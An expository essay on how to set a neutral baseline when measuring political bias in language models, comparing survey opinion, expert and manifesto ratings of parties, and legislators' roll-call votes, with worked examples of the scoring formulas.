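The most careful test built from survey questions doesn't use the public's answers to them. Faulborn and colleagues combined the Political Compass propositions with political statements from the joint questionnaire of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, whose makers document how they design and pilot their questions. GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase and a political opposite of each of the 89 statements. The researchers gave the models all three versions with ten different openings, ranging from no introduction to "I would be really happy if you would give me your opinion". This made 30 prompts per statement. They ran each prompt three times on each of eleven models, which produced 88,110 answers.

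Most of the answers were free text, so the team needed a program to sort them into agreement, disagreement, neutral and unrelated. An off-the-shelf classifier did badly. After further training on 1,320 answers that one of the researchers had labelled, it reached an F1 score of 0.93 (1 is perfect) on a separate test set, provided that the researchers discarded the answers it was unsure about. This removed about a third of the data. If hedged answers were the hardest to classify, the discarded answers probably included some of the most moderate ones.

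No model was clearly on the right. The base models were near zero with wide margins of error, and in all three open families (Falcon, Llama and Mistral) the post-trained models were further left than the base models. GPT-4 was close to the centre and GPT-3.5 was well to the left, but even the most left-leaning models were only about halfway to the extreme. Changing the prompt's opening made the most difference to GPT-3.5. The other post-trained models were steadier than the base models. One base version of Llama was moderately left-wing when the researchers asked for its opinion and far to the right when they asked it to "please respond".

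The Political Compass made GPT-3.5 look more left-wing overall than the survey statements did, and it had the same effect on the cultural scores of one Llama model and two Mistral models. GPT-4's scores were similar on both. The two sets of statements also ranked the models somewhat differently, with a Kendall's tau of 0.6 on cultural questions and 0.71 on economic ones (1 would mean an identical order). Faulborn and colleagues blame loaded and irrelevant propositions. They give the example of GPT-3.5 agreeing with the Political Compass statement that people who refuse work "should not expect society's support", and also with the survey statement that government should do more to provide for everyone. This shows that framing matters, but the Political Compass statement drew the more right-wing answer, so the example does not explain why the test made some models look more left-wing.

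A habit of agreeing can't explain it either. Törnberg and Schimmel counted 36 propositions in the Political Compass where agreement is right-wing and only 20 where it is left-wing, so a model that agrees too readily scores further right by their count. In the score that Faulborn and colleagues use, this habit cancels out because it raises net agreement with both sides equally. The wording of particular propositions is still the most likely cause, but the study did not remove the loaded ones to test this.

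Using questions from a respected survey improves the items, but the zero point still depends on which statements are listed as left-wing and which as right-wing. Using the respondents' answers as the baseline could fix this. For example, if a model scored −0.25 and the public scored −0.10 under the same formula (both figures are invented), the model's lean relative to the public would be −0.15.

The same gap between questions and respondents appears in a study that separates divisive topics from less divisive ones. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, gave 43 American, Chinese, European and Middle Eastern models questions from the 2024 pilot of the American National Election Studies, an academic survey of voters, and from Pew. They classed the presidential race, immigration, abortion and the question of which party handles each issue better as highly polarised.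 On these topics they labelled every answer pro-Democrat, pro-Republican or neutral, and calculated

score = (Democratic answers − Republican answers) / all answers × (1 − entropy / log₂3)

Here a positive score means a lean towards the Democrats. Entropy measures how scattered the answers are, from 0 if they all fall in one category to log₂3, about 1.58, if they divide evenly among the three. The entropy penalty is severe enough to cut the score of a model with 70% Democratic, 20% neutral and 10% Republican answers from 0.6 to 0.16. A score near zero can therefore mean either balance or just inconsistency, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge.

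The 41 models with usable answers averaged 0.23 and ranged from −0.39 for one of Google's Gemma models to 1.00 for Claude 3 Sonnet and the Chinese model InternLM 2.5. Peng and colleagues called 10 of them left-leaning, 19 centre-left and 12 centre-right. No model scored below −0.4, the cutoff for right-leaning. The scale has no category for the centre, so a model at −0.01 counts as centre-right. Neither a model's size nor its region of origin predicted its score. Many questions also went unanswered, especially by closed commercial models, which gave valid answers only 45% of the time on average.

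As with the survey statements in the other study, a score of zero on this scale is not the average American's position. For example, most Americans have long told pollsters that abortion should be legal in all or most cases, and the scoring key counts that answer as pro-Democrat.

On the less polarised topics, Peng and colleagues scored models for concern, accuracy or support for action and did not count the answers as partisan. The models fell into four clusters, one of which showed little concern about global issues and contained half of the centre-right models. But the division between more and less polarised topics looks doubtful. Climate change is on the less polarised list, although OpinionQA used it as an example of a wide partisan gap. Arming Ukraine is also on that list, although Republicans and Democrats were already 27 points apart on it by late 2023. The climate score has a further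 problem, because the published key gives the same top mark for being very worried about global warming as for being extremely sure that it isn't happening.

### Which public, and how to count it

Using a survey as a baseline requires choosing which population it should represent. Adults and voters are different populations, since nonvoters are on average younger and poorer than voters. Aldahoul and colleagues describe their comparison group as voters, but it comes from the Cooperative Election Study, which samples adults. Comparing a model with each party's supporters leaves out people who lean towards neither party. A company that sells one model worldwide has most of its potential users outside the United States, where none of these samples apply.

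The survey year matters because public opinion shifts. Törnberg and Schimmel tested models from 2024 and 2025 against opinions from 2017 to 2021, a gap they list as a limitation. Those surveys predate the collapse in Democratic support for tariffs and most of the fall in Republican support for school vaccine requirements. The resulting error could go in either direction, depending on the questions.

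A plain average over questions also gives more weight to topics with more questions. OpinionQA has 155 questions on gender attitudes, 19 on immigration and 4 on abortion. If a model scored 0.9 on every gender question and 0.6 on every abortion question, the average over those 159 questions would be 0.89. Weighting the two topics equally would give 0.75. Projection has a similar problem, because a large block of similar questions can largely determine the main component.

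Some people answer survey questions without having an opinion. In the 1960s Philip Converse found that many Americans, interviewed about the same issues several times over a few years, changed their answers as if at random. A survey baseline gives these answers the same weight as considered ones. Excluding people who know little about politics would make the answers more stable, but the remaining sample would be richer and better educated than the public. Deliberative polls instead give a random sample of people briefings and time for discussion before asking for their views. They are expensive, and they measure what the public might think under better conditions rather than what it thinks now.

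Leaving out people with no opinion can make minority support look like a majority. If 40% favour a policy, 30% oppose it and 30% aren't sure, dropping the last group raises measured support to 57%. Similarly, dropping a model's refusals removes the answers in which it declined to take a position.

### Should the majority define neutrality?

The democratic argument for this baseline is that it takes the choice of a political centre away from AI companies and academics. Each person's opinion counts once, anyone can check the figures, and a new survey can correct an old one. Surveys can also reveal groups whose views a model rarely expresses, whatever their politics. Shibani Santurkar, the first author of the OpinionQA study, told Stanford HAI that models "should be more closely aligned" with the public. But she warned that OpinionQA is not a benchmark to optimise, and its developers accept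 that exactly matching public opinion could be a bad goal.

Matching the distribution of public opinion is also an odd goal in practice. If 60% of the public favours a policy, a perfectly representative model would express support for it in 60% of conversations and opposition in the other 40%, so no single user would get a representative answer. A model that always expressed the average opinion would be consistent, but if the public is split into two camps, the average may be a position that hardly anyone holds.

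A more serious objection is that majorities can be wrong about facts. Defenders of the survey baseline can reply that it should cover only questions of value, with facts scored for accuracy. Peng and colleagues did roughly this with five pairs of statements, one true and one false in each. Some of the truths were awkward for Republicans, such as Biden's legitimate victory in 2020, and others for Democrats, such as the classified documents in Biden's garage. The models averaged 2.75 out of 5, barely better than guessing. Separating facts from values works for pairs like these, but less well for a question that mixes the two, such as whether tariffs are good for the country.

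Majorities can also be wrong about rights. In 1958, Gallup found that only 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people. A model that defended such marriages would have been far from public opinion, and a developer who tuned it towards public opinion would have made it worse. One reply is that a baseline is only a point to measure from, and a model can be right to differ from it. That is a good answer for researchers, but it is weaker once governments and companies treat distance from the baseline as a defect to remove, as neutrality requirements encourage them to do. Another reply is that democracies protect some rights from majority votes, so a test could leave out questions about those rights. But people disagree about which rights qualify (abortion is an obvious case), and whoever decides regains much of the power that the survey was supposed to take away.

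A survey baseline is therefore better for describing a model's answers than for judging whether they are neutral. People can check whether the answers are closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on particular questions in particular years, even if they disagree about what neutrality requires.

### When a survey drops or rewords a question

Pollsters drop questions to save space or because a topic is no longer current. In distribution matching, dropping a question can change a model's average score even if neither the model nor public opinion has changed. If a model averages 0.80 over 20 questions and scores 0.40 on one of them, removing that question raises the average to 0.82.

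Missing answers are a bigger problem for projection because the formula needs an answer to every question. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* could not place anyone from Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan or Uzbekistan, since at least one of the ten questions had no valid answers there. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) uses only countries with complete data, which leaves 88, compared with 107 in the earlier study, mainly because of gaps in the European data. Losing those countries changes the average country and therefore the zero point. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) keeps nine countries with missing components, warns that their positions are less precise, and repeats its main analysis without them. It also weights the items equally to apply the same rule to people and models. Whichever approach researchers choose, they need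 to drop the same items for the model as for the public. Otherwise, part of the difference between the two will come from the missing items.

When a survey question is reworded, the answers can change even if opinion hasn't. Pollsters usually measure this effect by asking half of a sample the old question and the other half the new one at the same time. Suppose 58% support a policy under the old wording and 52% under the new one, and a year later 55% support it under the new wording. Support has risen by 3 points, but comparing the 55% with the original 58% would make it look as if it had fallen by 3. A researcher who tracks a model against this series also has to ask the model both versions, because the new wording may shift the model's answers more than the public's, or in the opposite direction.

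## Can expert judgements of parties supply the baseline?

Expert surveys ask political scientists to place parties on a political scale, rather than asking the public for its own views. A model's answers might fall close to the German Greens on that scale, or to the right of Britain's Labour Party. In countries with many parties, comparing a model with individual parties is more informative than comparing it with two camps.

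The Chapel Hill Expert Survey (CHES) has rated European parties for longer than any other expert survey. Its first wave, in 1999, covered 143 parties in 14 Western European countries, according to its website. Further waves followed in 2002, 2006, 2010, 2014, 2019 and 2024. *The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe* (Rovny, Polk and colleagues, 2025) reports that 609 specialists in political parties and European integration rated 279 parties in 31 countries in the latest wave.

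Experts usually rate only the parties of the country they study. They place each party's leadership on scales from 0 to 10, and the party's position is the average of their ratings. On the economic scale, parties near 0 want government to play a large part in the economy, and parties near 10 want privatisation, low taxes and little regulation. The cultural scale, GAL-TAN, runs from green, alternative and libertarian to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist. Parties at the GAL end favour wider personal freedoms, such as access to abortion, while those at the TAN end put order and tradition first. Other items cover single issues, and immigration has been one of them since 2006.

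### Manifestos and party questionnaires

The Manifesto Project analyses the election manifestos of parties in 67 countries. Its trained coders divide each manifesto into short statements, assign each to a policy category and report the percentage in each category. Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, stress that these percentages measure how much a party wrote about an issue, not the party's stance on it. They also warn that the category names can mislead. For example, "Economic Goals" holds only the general statements that fit nowhere else, so a party with a detailed economic programme scores low on it.

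The project's standard left-right score, RILE, adds up the percentages for 13 categories that count as right-wing and subtracts those for 13 that count as left-wing. The lists are the same in every country and year, which makes it easy to compare manifestos across decades. But support for protectionism is on the left-wing list and opposition to it is on the right-wing one, so RILE would count the Republican turn towards tariffs as a move to the left.

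In a voting advice application, parties state their own positions, or individual candidates do, as in Switzerland's Smartvote. Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education has published one, the Wahl-O-Mat, before every major election since 2002. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (Dormuth, Franke and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A team that includes political scientists, statisticians and young voters writes the statements. The parties answer "agree", "neutral" or "disagree" and may add a short justification. Users then answer the same statements, give double weight to any they find important, and see which parties match them best. The 2025 edition had 38 statements, on topics such as military support for Ukraine and a minimum wage of 15 euros by 2026. The list is new for each election. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, combines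 the lists from the last four federal elections, which contain 4,788 positions from 64 parties.

A party can answer "neutral" to avoid admitting an unpopular position, and its manifesto may mostly cover whatever is in the news. Experts can allow for both problems, but they may rate a party's reputation instead of its current policy.

### Placing a model among the parties

No CHES expert has rated a language model, so researchers need items that both the parties and the model have answered. They look for a rule that predicts the parties' expert ratings from their answers, and then apply the rule to the model's answers. Suppose three parties give right-wing answers to 20%, 50% and 80% of the items, and experts rate them 3, 4.5 and 6 on the economic scale. The rule

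position = 2 + 5 × share of right-wing answers

fits all three exactly. A model that gives right-wing answers to 35% of the items would then be at 3.75. (These numbers are invented.) Studies with real data give each item its own weight, as *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* does with recorded votes. A country has far fewer parties than items, so many different sets of weights would fit the parties equally well. A model that combines answers in a way no party does still gets a position, but the parties offer little evidence that the position is right.

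The recent studies of German parties report how often a model agrees with each party instead of using an expert scale. Dormuth and colleagues gave three models the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements from 2025, five times each, and calculated agreement with the Wahl-O-Mat's own formula, including the double weights.

| Party | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 (distilled) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | 79.6% | 84.8% | 73.6% | 79.3% |
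| SPD (centre-left) | 75.3% | 86.3% | 68.1% | 76.6% |
| Left Party | 80.7% | 77.5% | 70.2% | 76.1% |
| BSW (economically left, culturally conservative) | 65.1% | 67.5% | 56.8% | 63.1% |
| CDU/CSU (centre-right) | 47.5% | 45.2% | 49.4% | 47.3% |
| FDP (free-market liberal) | 40.6% | 43.5% | 51.9% | 45.3% |
| AfD (radical right) | 26.9% | 25.4% | 32.2% | 28.2% |

Without the double weights, the formula is

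agreement = the average over all statements of [1 − |party's answer − model's answer| / 2]

where "agree" is 0, "neutral" is 1 and "disagree" is 2. A model that answered "neutral" to everything would therefore score 50% with a party that never did. The 47% for the CDU/CSU is close to that, while the 28% for the AfD means that the models usually took the opposite side.

DeepSeek V3 responded that it was neutral until the researchers told it to assume the role of a voter, and GPT-4o sometimes had to be prompted to behave like a human. Results obtained with these prompts therefore describe role-played answers rather than the models' ordinary ones. Even so, neither prompt made the models answer like a typical German voter, since almost half of voters chose the CDU/CSU or the AfD that February.

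In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) put the same 38 statements to open models of different sizes and gave each model a single left–right score. They assigned the five main parties in the Bundestag, the German parliament, evenly spaced positions in seating order: the Left Party at −1, the SPD at −0.5, the Greens at 0, the CDU/CSU at 0.5 and the AfD at 1. A model's score is the average of these positions, weighted by its agreement with each party. Every model scored below 0. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged 9% of the way from 0 to −1, those with 32 billion averaged 14% and the largest averaged 22%.

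Those percentages understate the lean, because even someone who answered every statement exactly as the Left Party did would share many answers with other parties. In an invented example, someone who agreed 100% with the Left Party, 80% with the SPD and the Greens, 40% with the CDU/CSU and 20% with the AfD would score only 31% to the left. The researchers compare the models with the actual seats in the Bundestag, which they put at 37% to the right, but their formula gives about 21% with the official seat numbers. The comparison is also uneven, because each seat belongs to one party while a model's agreement is spread over all five.

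The zero point is also debatable, because the Greens sit there even though Exler and colleagues describe the party as centre-left. They acknowledge that the score also depends on the political landscape. Their formula gives a lean of 20% to the left when applied to the averages in the table. In January 2025, polls suggested that the Left Party might win no seats. If that had happened and the four remaining parties had been evenly spaced from −1 to 1, the same answers would have given a lean of 26% to the left.

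Something similar happened between two real elections. Exler and colleagues compared their results with an earlier study that used another edition of the Wahl-O-Mat. The models included in both studies agreed less with centre-right parties and the far left in the newer study, and more with the far right. But the statements had changed and the parties had given new answers, so the difference is weak evidence about the models themselves.

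### A fixed standard or the national centre

An expert who calls a party centrist may mean centrist by some general standard or centrist for that country. If American and Danish experts have different centres in mind, a score of 5 stands for different positions in the two countries. This is differential item functioning, in which people who agree about what they are rating use the scale differently.

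CHES tests whether experts use the scale in the same way by including anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary parties that every expert rates alongside the real ones. One party wants steep taxes on high incomes and a strong government role in redistributing wealth. Another wants small government, privatisation and low taxes. The third falls between them and supports welfare policies within a market economy. Because every expert reads the same descriptions, differences in their ratings reveal differences in how they use the scale.

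de la Cerda, Bakker and colleagues (2025), in *A Global Scale of Economic Left-Right Party Positions*, used the vignettes to correct the ratings of 434 parties in 48 countries by 666 experts. They dropped eight experts who had put the imaginary parties in the wrong order. Their model, Bayesian Aldrich-McKelvey scaling, treats each rating as a distorted view of a true position:

rating = shift + stretch × true position + error

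The shift is an expert's tendency to place every party too far left (negative) or too far right (positive). A stretch above 1 means the expert exaggerates the distances between parties. In a simple example of the correction, there is no error, and the left-wing vignette truly belongs at 2 and the right-wing one at 8. Two experts in different countries each give a local party a 5.

| Expert (invented) | Rating of left vignette | Rating of right vignette | Shift | Stretch | Rating of local party | Corrected position |
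|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 7 | −1 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 9 | −1.67 | 1.33 | 5 | 5 |

Expert A places both vignettes one point too far left, so the correction moves A's local party from 5 to 6. Expert B exaggerates distances from the middle in both directions, so B's party, which is in the middle, stays at 5. The two parties had the same score before the correction but are a point apart after it.

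In the real data, experts seem to judge partly by national standards. American experts placed the middle vignette much further left than most others did. Danish experts placed the small-government party further right than other experts did, probably because they are used to a generous welfare state. The correction moves American parties to the right, the Democrats more than the Republicans, and Latin American parties to the left. Israeli experts exaggerated the differences between parties, and Australian experts understated them slightly.

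But the corrections are small. The corrected and original positions correlate at 0.992. When both are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average party moved by 0.02 and the most affected one by 0.10. The original ratings are probably good enough for comparisons within Europe, but they are riskier for comparing a European party with an American one.

How much an expert's distortion matters also depends on the baseline. Suppose a researcher uses one set of experts' ratings both to place the model and to calculate the baseline, such as the average party. If M and B are the undistorted positions of the model and the baseline, the measured lean is

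(shift + stretch × M) − (shift + stretch × B) = stretch × (M − B)

The shift caused by the experts' habits cancels out unless the researcher treats 5 as neutral. In that case the shift remains, because 5 is fixed whatever the experts' habits are.

The study compares experts across countries but not across years, and only on the economic scale. The cultural scale may be more vulnerable to changing standards. No country had legalised same-sex marriage when CHES began in 1999, and a party that proposed civil partnerships for gay couples would have looked liberal. In much of Western Europe today, a party that offered civil partnerships instead of marriage would look conservative. If a party had kept the same policy throughout, an expert who judged it by current standards would record a move towards TAN. To detect this, researchers would need to compare ratings of the same cultural vignettes across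 waves.

### Do the ratings move when the parties do?

The CHES ratings mostly show continuity over 25 years. Rovny and colleagues examined the radical right, whose economic positions political scientists have long debated. These parties' average economic position in Western Europe moved slightly left between 2002 and 2014 and then back to the right, while in Central and Eastern Europe it moved right. Most changes from one survey wave to the next were not statistically significant.

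Some of the movement also came from new parties. Spain's Vox and Germany's AfD are further right on economics than older radical-right parties such as France's National Rally. A baseline that averages party positions can therefore shift when a party enters or leaves, even if no party changes position.

The relationships between issues changed more clearly. The correlation between parties' positions on immigration and on European integration rose from 0.31 in 2014 to 0.53 in 2024. Since 2002, the correlation between parties' positions on the economy and on European integration has weakened to nearly zero. If a researcher fitted the weights to parties from the early 2000s, a model's views on the European Union would affect its estimated economic position, although the two are almost uncorrelated in today's parties.

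Stable ratings could mean that parties seldom move or that experts are slow to notice. The changing correlations show that experts do not just repeat old ratings, but they do not show how quickly experts respond when a single party changes its position. Recorded votes provide a partial check for parties that have seats.

The gaps between waves are a more practical problem. According to Pew Research Center's *Classifying parties as populist*, experts in the 2019 wave rated parties between February and May 2020, so they had to remember the previous year. A smaller survey in 2017 covered 132 parties (Bakker, Hooghe and colleagues, 2018). CHES collected its latest ratings of German parties in October and November 2024. The CDU/CSU then campaigned on keeping Germany's constitutional limit on borrowing, but voted to loosen it in March 2025. A researcher who tests a model against the 2024 ratings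 in 2026 is comparing the model with the party as it was before that vote.

### The politics of the ratings

Experts' own political views affect their ratings a little. De la Cerda and colleagues found that right-wing experts tend to place parties further left than left-wing experts do. The predicted difference in shift between experts at opposite ends of the spectrum is 0.15, on a scale where the parties run from −1.87 to 1.87. Experts with more extreme views also see bigger differences between parties. The correction removes distortions that vary from expert to expert. If nearly all experts shared a bias, however, the model could not distinguish it from the parties' true positions, because it has no outside standard to compare the ratings with.

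Experts and the public can place the same parties quite differently. The Chapel Hill Expert Survey (2025) shared YouGov figures that place British parties on a scale from −100 (very left) to +100 (very right). Britons put Labour at −36 and the Conservatives at +51, while experts put them at −24 and +53. The midpoint between the two parties is therefore +7.5 according to the public and +14.5 according to the experts. Neither midpoint is obviously the right baseline. The public's ratings show how voters understand "left" and "right", but many voters know little about what the parties propose.

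Choosing the dimensions also involves a political judgement. GAL-TAN combines environmental policy, personal freedom and nationalism, so a model whose answers favour both strict climate policy and strict policing could score near the middle even if few of its answers are moderate. In 2024, CHES added items on whether courts should be independent and whether leaders should face constraints on their power. Radical-right parties supported these checks least, by a wide margin, and parties that supported them more also tended to support European integration. A test that includes these items therefore places a model that defends independent courts closer to pro-European parties and further from the radical right. The ratings cannot show whether this is a political lean or a commitment that any model in a democracy should have.

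In a voting advice application, the choice of statements plays the same role. The Wahl-O-Mat is meant to help voters tell parties apart, so statements on which every party agrees are of little use to it. That exaggerates the distance between a model and the parties it disagrees with. If the editors had added ten statements that all the parties and all three models in the table accepted, average agreement with the AfD would have risen from 28% to about 43%. The gap between the Greens and the AfD would have shrunk from 51 points to 40. (This ignores the double weights.)

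### Language models as the experts

Recruiting hundreds of experts is hard, and CHES left Luxembourg out of its 2024 wave because too few took part. Researchers have therefore asked language models to rate parties. Benoit (2025) had several models read political texts and found that their average estimates on six issues correlated highly with those of country specialists. In *Mapping (A)Ideology*, Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues (2025) instead asked GPT-3.5 to compare pairs of European parties. Its scores matched expert and public ratings better than they matched manifestos. Di Leo and colleagues conclude that the model captured parties' reputations more than their policies, and that experts and models may rely on similar cues and share similar biases.

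If a language model rates the parties, using its ratings as the baseline for a test of political bias can be circular. In another invented example, a model's answers are at 4 and the parties' true midpoint is 5, so the model leans left by 1 point. A second model, trained on much the same text, rates the parties and puts their midpoint at 4.2. The measured lean falls to 0.2 points because the two models share a distortion. Human ratings offer some protection, and Rovny and colleagues point out that researchers still check model-based estimates against CHES. But agreement with CHES is weaker evidence if the model's training data included the published ratings or articles that discuss them.

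The best case for using models as raters involves a political shock. In early 2025, the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) coordinated mass layoffs across American federal agencies. Researchers wanted to know whether agencies with a liberal reputation had suffered more. It was too late to ask experts, because knowing which agencies had been hit could bias their judgement. In *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys*, Wu (2025) instead used three open models released before the layoffs. Wu asked each model three times, for every pair of 123 agencies, which one people perceived as more liberal.

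Wu converted the answers into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which

log(probability that A wins / probability that B wins) = A's score − B's score

If the models call agency A more liberal than agency B three times out of four, A's score is higher by log 3, or about 1.1. The scores correlated at 0.80 to 0.90 with a 2014 survey of federal executives. For all three models, agencies that scored as more liberal were more likely to have had layoffs, even after accounting for budget and staff size.

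An old model can thus preserve political reputations from an earlier period, which would help reconstruct a baseline that nobody measured at the time. Wu sets two conditions for using a model this way. There must be a good theoretical reason to think the quality being measured matters, and experts must be unable to supply the ratings now, though they could have before the shock. Ordinary ratings of European parties usually fail the second condition because the experts are still available. Bradley-Terry scores also have no natural zero, so they show which agency or party is further left, but someone still has to decide where the centre is.

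Models may be much worse at judging how much a party emphasises an issue than at ranking parties by emphasis. Attia and Chudziak tested seven models on eight Japanese and South Korean parties, using the Manifesto Project's figures as the answer key. When picking which of four parties most emphasised an issue, the models were right 58.1% of the time, compared with 22.2% for the best fixed guess. When placing one party on a four-level scale of emphasis, they were right only 22.4% of the time, while giving the same answer to every question would have scored 37.9%. They mostly overestimated emphasis, rating an issue as a moderate or core priority in 72.2% of cases when the true figure was 33.7%.

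The study measured emphasis, so models might do better at placing parties from left to right. But a baseline needs the parties' levels, not just their order. Accuracy rose to 95.6% when Attia and Chudziak put the correct levels in the prompt, which suggests that the models could use the scale but did not know the levels. Supplying them does not help a researcher who needs a model to estimate them.

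## Can the votes and words of legislators supply the baseline?

Legislators vote on hundreds of questions a year, and the official record of a roll-call vote shows who took which side. A researcher can put the same bills to a language model and see whose votes its answers match. Votes have an advantage over expert ratings because they show what politicians did rather than what somebody thinks of them. But politicians also decide which questions come to a vote, and many of them vote as their party tells them to.

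### From votes to positions

The standard method estimates each legislator's ideal point, the position on a political scale that best accounts for their votes. Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, derive it from distances. Suppose a legislator's ideal point is x. A bill would move policy to the point y, and if it fails, policy stays at q. The legislator dislikes each outcome in proportion to the square of its distance from x. Some random noise stands for everything the scale leaves out, such as a favour owed to a colleague. The advantage of voting yes is then

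(x − q)² − (x − y)² + noise = 2(y − q)x − (y² − q²) + noise

The x² terms cancel, so the advantage rises or falls in a straight line as x increases. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the probability of a yes vote is

P(yes) = Φ(βx − α), where β = 2(y − q)/σ and α = (y² − q²)/σ

The function Φ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. β is positive if the bill moves policy to the right and negative if it moves policy to the left, and the further β is from 0, the more sharply the bill divides left from right. The probability is 50% at the bill's cut point, x = α/β, which equals (y + q)/2 and so lies halfway between the bill and the existing policy. Legislators on one side of the cut point will probably vote yes and those on the other side no.

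Exam designers use the same equation, with a pupil's ability in place of x and a question's difficulty in place of α. Under a slightly different assumption about the noise, the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−(βx − α)), takes the place of Φ. It is easier to calculate and in practice gives nearly the same results.

In an invented example of the logistic version, three legislators are at −1, 0 and +1. A wealth tax has β = −2 and a cut point of −0.5, a pension rise has β = −2 and a cut point of 0.5, and a business tax cut has β = 2 and a cut point of 0.

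| | Left-winger (−1) | Centrist (0) | Right-winger (+1) | Language model's vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of yes on the wealth tax | 73% | 27% | 5% | No |
| Chance of yes on the pension rise | 95% | 73% | 27% | Yes |
| Chance of yes on the business tax cut | 12% | 50% | 88% | No |
| Chance of casting all three of the model's votes | 23% | 27% | 3% | |

The researcher places the language model at the position where its three votes would have been most probable. For the centrist, the chance of casting those votes is 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.50, or 27%. The chance peaks at 33% when x is −0.4, which puts the model between the left-winger and the centrist. The chance is not much lower at nearby positions, so three bills are far too few to place the model with confidence.

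A model that voted yes on everything would also land at −0.4. When all the bills divide people equally sharply, the estimate depends only on the number of left-moving bills the model supports minus the number of right-moving ones. That difference is 1 for both models (1 − 0 for the model in the table and 2 − 1 for the one that always votes yes). The always-yes votes fit the scale much less well, but a researcher who reported only the position would miss that.

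Real studies estimate the bills' numbers and the legislators' positions together. For the US Senate of 1997–98, with 100 members and 534 non-unanimous votes, Clinton and colleagues count 1,168 unknowns. The votes can't determine the scale's origin, unit or direction. Adding 5 to the position of every legislator and every bill leaves all the distances unchanged. Doubling every distance makes the squared distances four times as large, which changes nothing if the noise is also four times as large. Reversing left and right fits the votes equally well.

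A researcher can set the scale's zero point, unit and direction by fixing the positions of two legislators, for example Edward Kennedy, a liberal Democrat, at −1 and Jesse Helms, a conservative Republican, at +1. Zero is then halfway between Kennedy and Helms, which nobody has shown to be politically neutral. In the toy example, fixing the centrist at −1 and the right-winger at +1 would put the language model at −1.8 instead of −0.4, with the same legislators on either side of it. Another convention sets the average legislator to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. This makes the average member of one particular legislature the baseline, and the researcher still has to choose which end is the left.

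### Linking one year to the next

Two senators who never served together never voted on the same bill, so comparing them requires a link between their scales. NOMINATE, a family of methods that Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed from the 1980s onwards, links them through members who served in several Congresses, which is a form of bridging. One version, DW-NOMINATE, lets each member's ideal point move over a career, but only in a straight line. Another version, Common Space, holds it constant.

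Bateman and Lapinski (2016), in *Ideal Points and American Political Development*, describe how Common Space works. Each session of each chamber first gets a scale of its own. Then the method uses the long-serving members to estimate

score in one session = shift + stretch × career position

Suppose three veterans have career positions of −0.4, 0 and 0.4, and score −0.6, 0.2 and 1.0 in a new session. The shift is 0.2 and the stretch is 2. A newcomer who scores 0.6 in that session then has a career position of (0.6 − 0.2)/2 = 0.2. (These numbers are invented.)

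If all three veterans had moved to the right by the same amount, the method would miss the move, because it would treat the change as a property of that session's scale and remove it. Letting members move in straight lines helps only a little, because a sudden change of mind mid-career still appears as a slow drift. The links also depend only on votes, not on what the bills would have done, so the scores can stay almost the same if both parties change their policies while the same people go on voting together.

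### Civil rights votes since 1877

Bateman, Clinton and Lapinski, in *A House Divided?*, tested the links on an issue where historians know roughly what the answer should be. They used DW-NOMINATE scores for everyone who served in the U.S. House between 1877 and 2011 to estimate how each member would have voted on two old questions. In 1877, the House voted on whether to bar the government from using the army to keep the peace at polling stations, where soldiers had protected Black voters in the South. In 1922, it voted on a bill against lynching.

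The scores imply that modern Democrats, including the civil rights leader John Lewis, would have opposed the anti-lynching bill. They also imply that Alexander Stephens, the former vice president of the Confederacy, would have been more willing than Lewis to let the army protect Black voters. This happens because Democrats are always to the left of Republicans on this scale, even in years when they were the more conservative party on race. A language model asked about the 1922 bill today would almost certainly support it, as the Republicans of the time did, and its answer would count as right-wing on such a scale.

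Bateman and colleagues then built a new scale from civil rights votes alone, with each member's position fixed for life. This put the parties in a believable order, with Republicans starting out more liberal than Democrats and the two gradually changing places. But the scale still rated the median Republican of 2009 just as conservative on race as the median Southern Democrat of 1877.

The problem lay in the cut points, which should have moved left as a series of laws from 1957 onwards strengthened the protection of Black voters, each building on the last. Instead, the estimated cut points moved right. In 2006, for example, the House renewed the Voting Rights Act by 390 votes to 33. If the positions on the scale keep their meaning, the equation can fit such a lopsided vote only by putting the cut point far to the right, so that nearly everyone falls on the yes side. It cannot represent the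 fact that most members had come to accept policies that once divided the country.

To correct this, the researchers added votes that members never cast but almost certainly would have. Anyone who voted for the Voting Rights Act of 1965 would presumably have voted for the weaker Civil Rights Act of 1957, and anyone who opposed the 1957 act would have opposed the 1965 one. The rule doesn't work in the other direction, since a supporter of the weaker law might reject the stronger one. In 4,166 cases where members had voted on more than one of the linked laws, 358 votes broke the rule, often because a long-serving member had changed position.

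With the extra votes, the party medians ran from about −0.5 to 0.75 in 1877 and from −0.5 to 0 in 2009. The gap in 2009 was therefore 40% as wide as in 1877, and it lay entirely within what had once been the liberal half. Without the extra votes, the parties of 2009 looked as far apart as those of the 1870s. The corrected estimates are much easier to believe, but they depend on the researchers' judgement of which laws belong together, and Bateman and colleagues accept that no statistical test can show how far back such comparisons can reach.

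A language model can vote on the bills of 1957, 1965 and 2006, but it would apply present-day knowledge and values to all of them, so its votes are not an ideal link between those years. For example, supporting the 1957 bill was controversial at the time and is nearly universal now.

### The same questions for twelve years

Another way to separate changes in politicians from changes in bills is to ask politicians the same questions repeatedly. In *Parsing Party Polarization in Congress*, Moskowitz, Rogowski and Snyder (2022) used a questionnaire that Project Vote Smart sent to candidates before each election. They kept only the questions that appeared in every questionnaire from 1996 to 2008 and applied the NOMINATE method to the answers.

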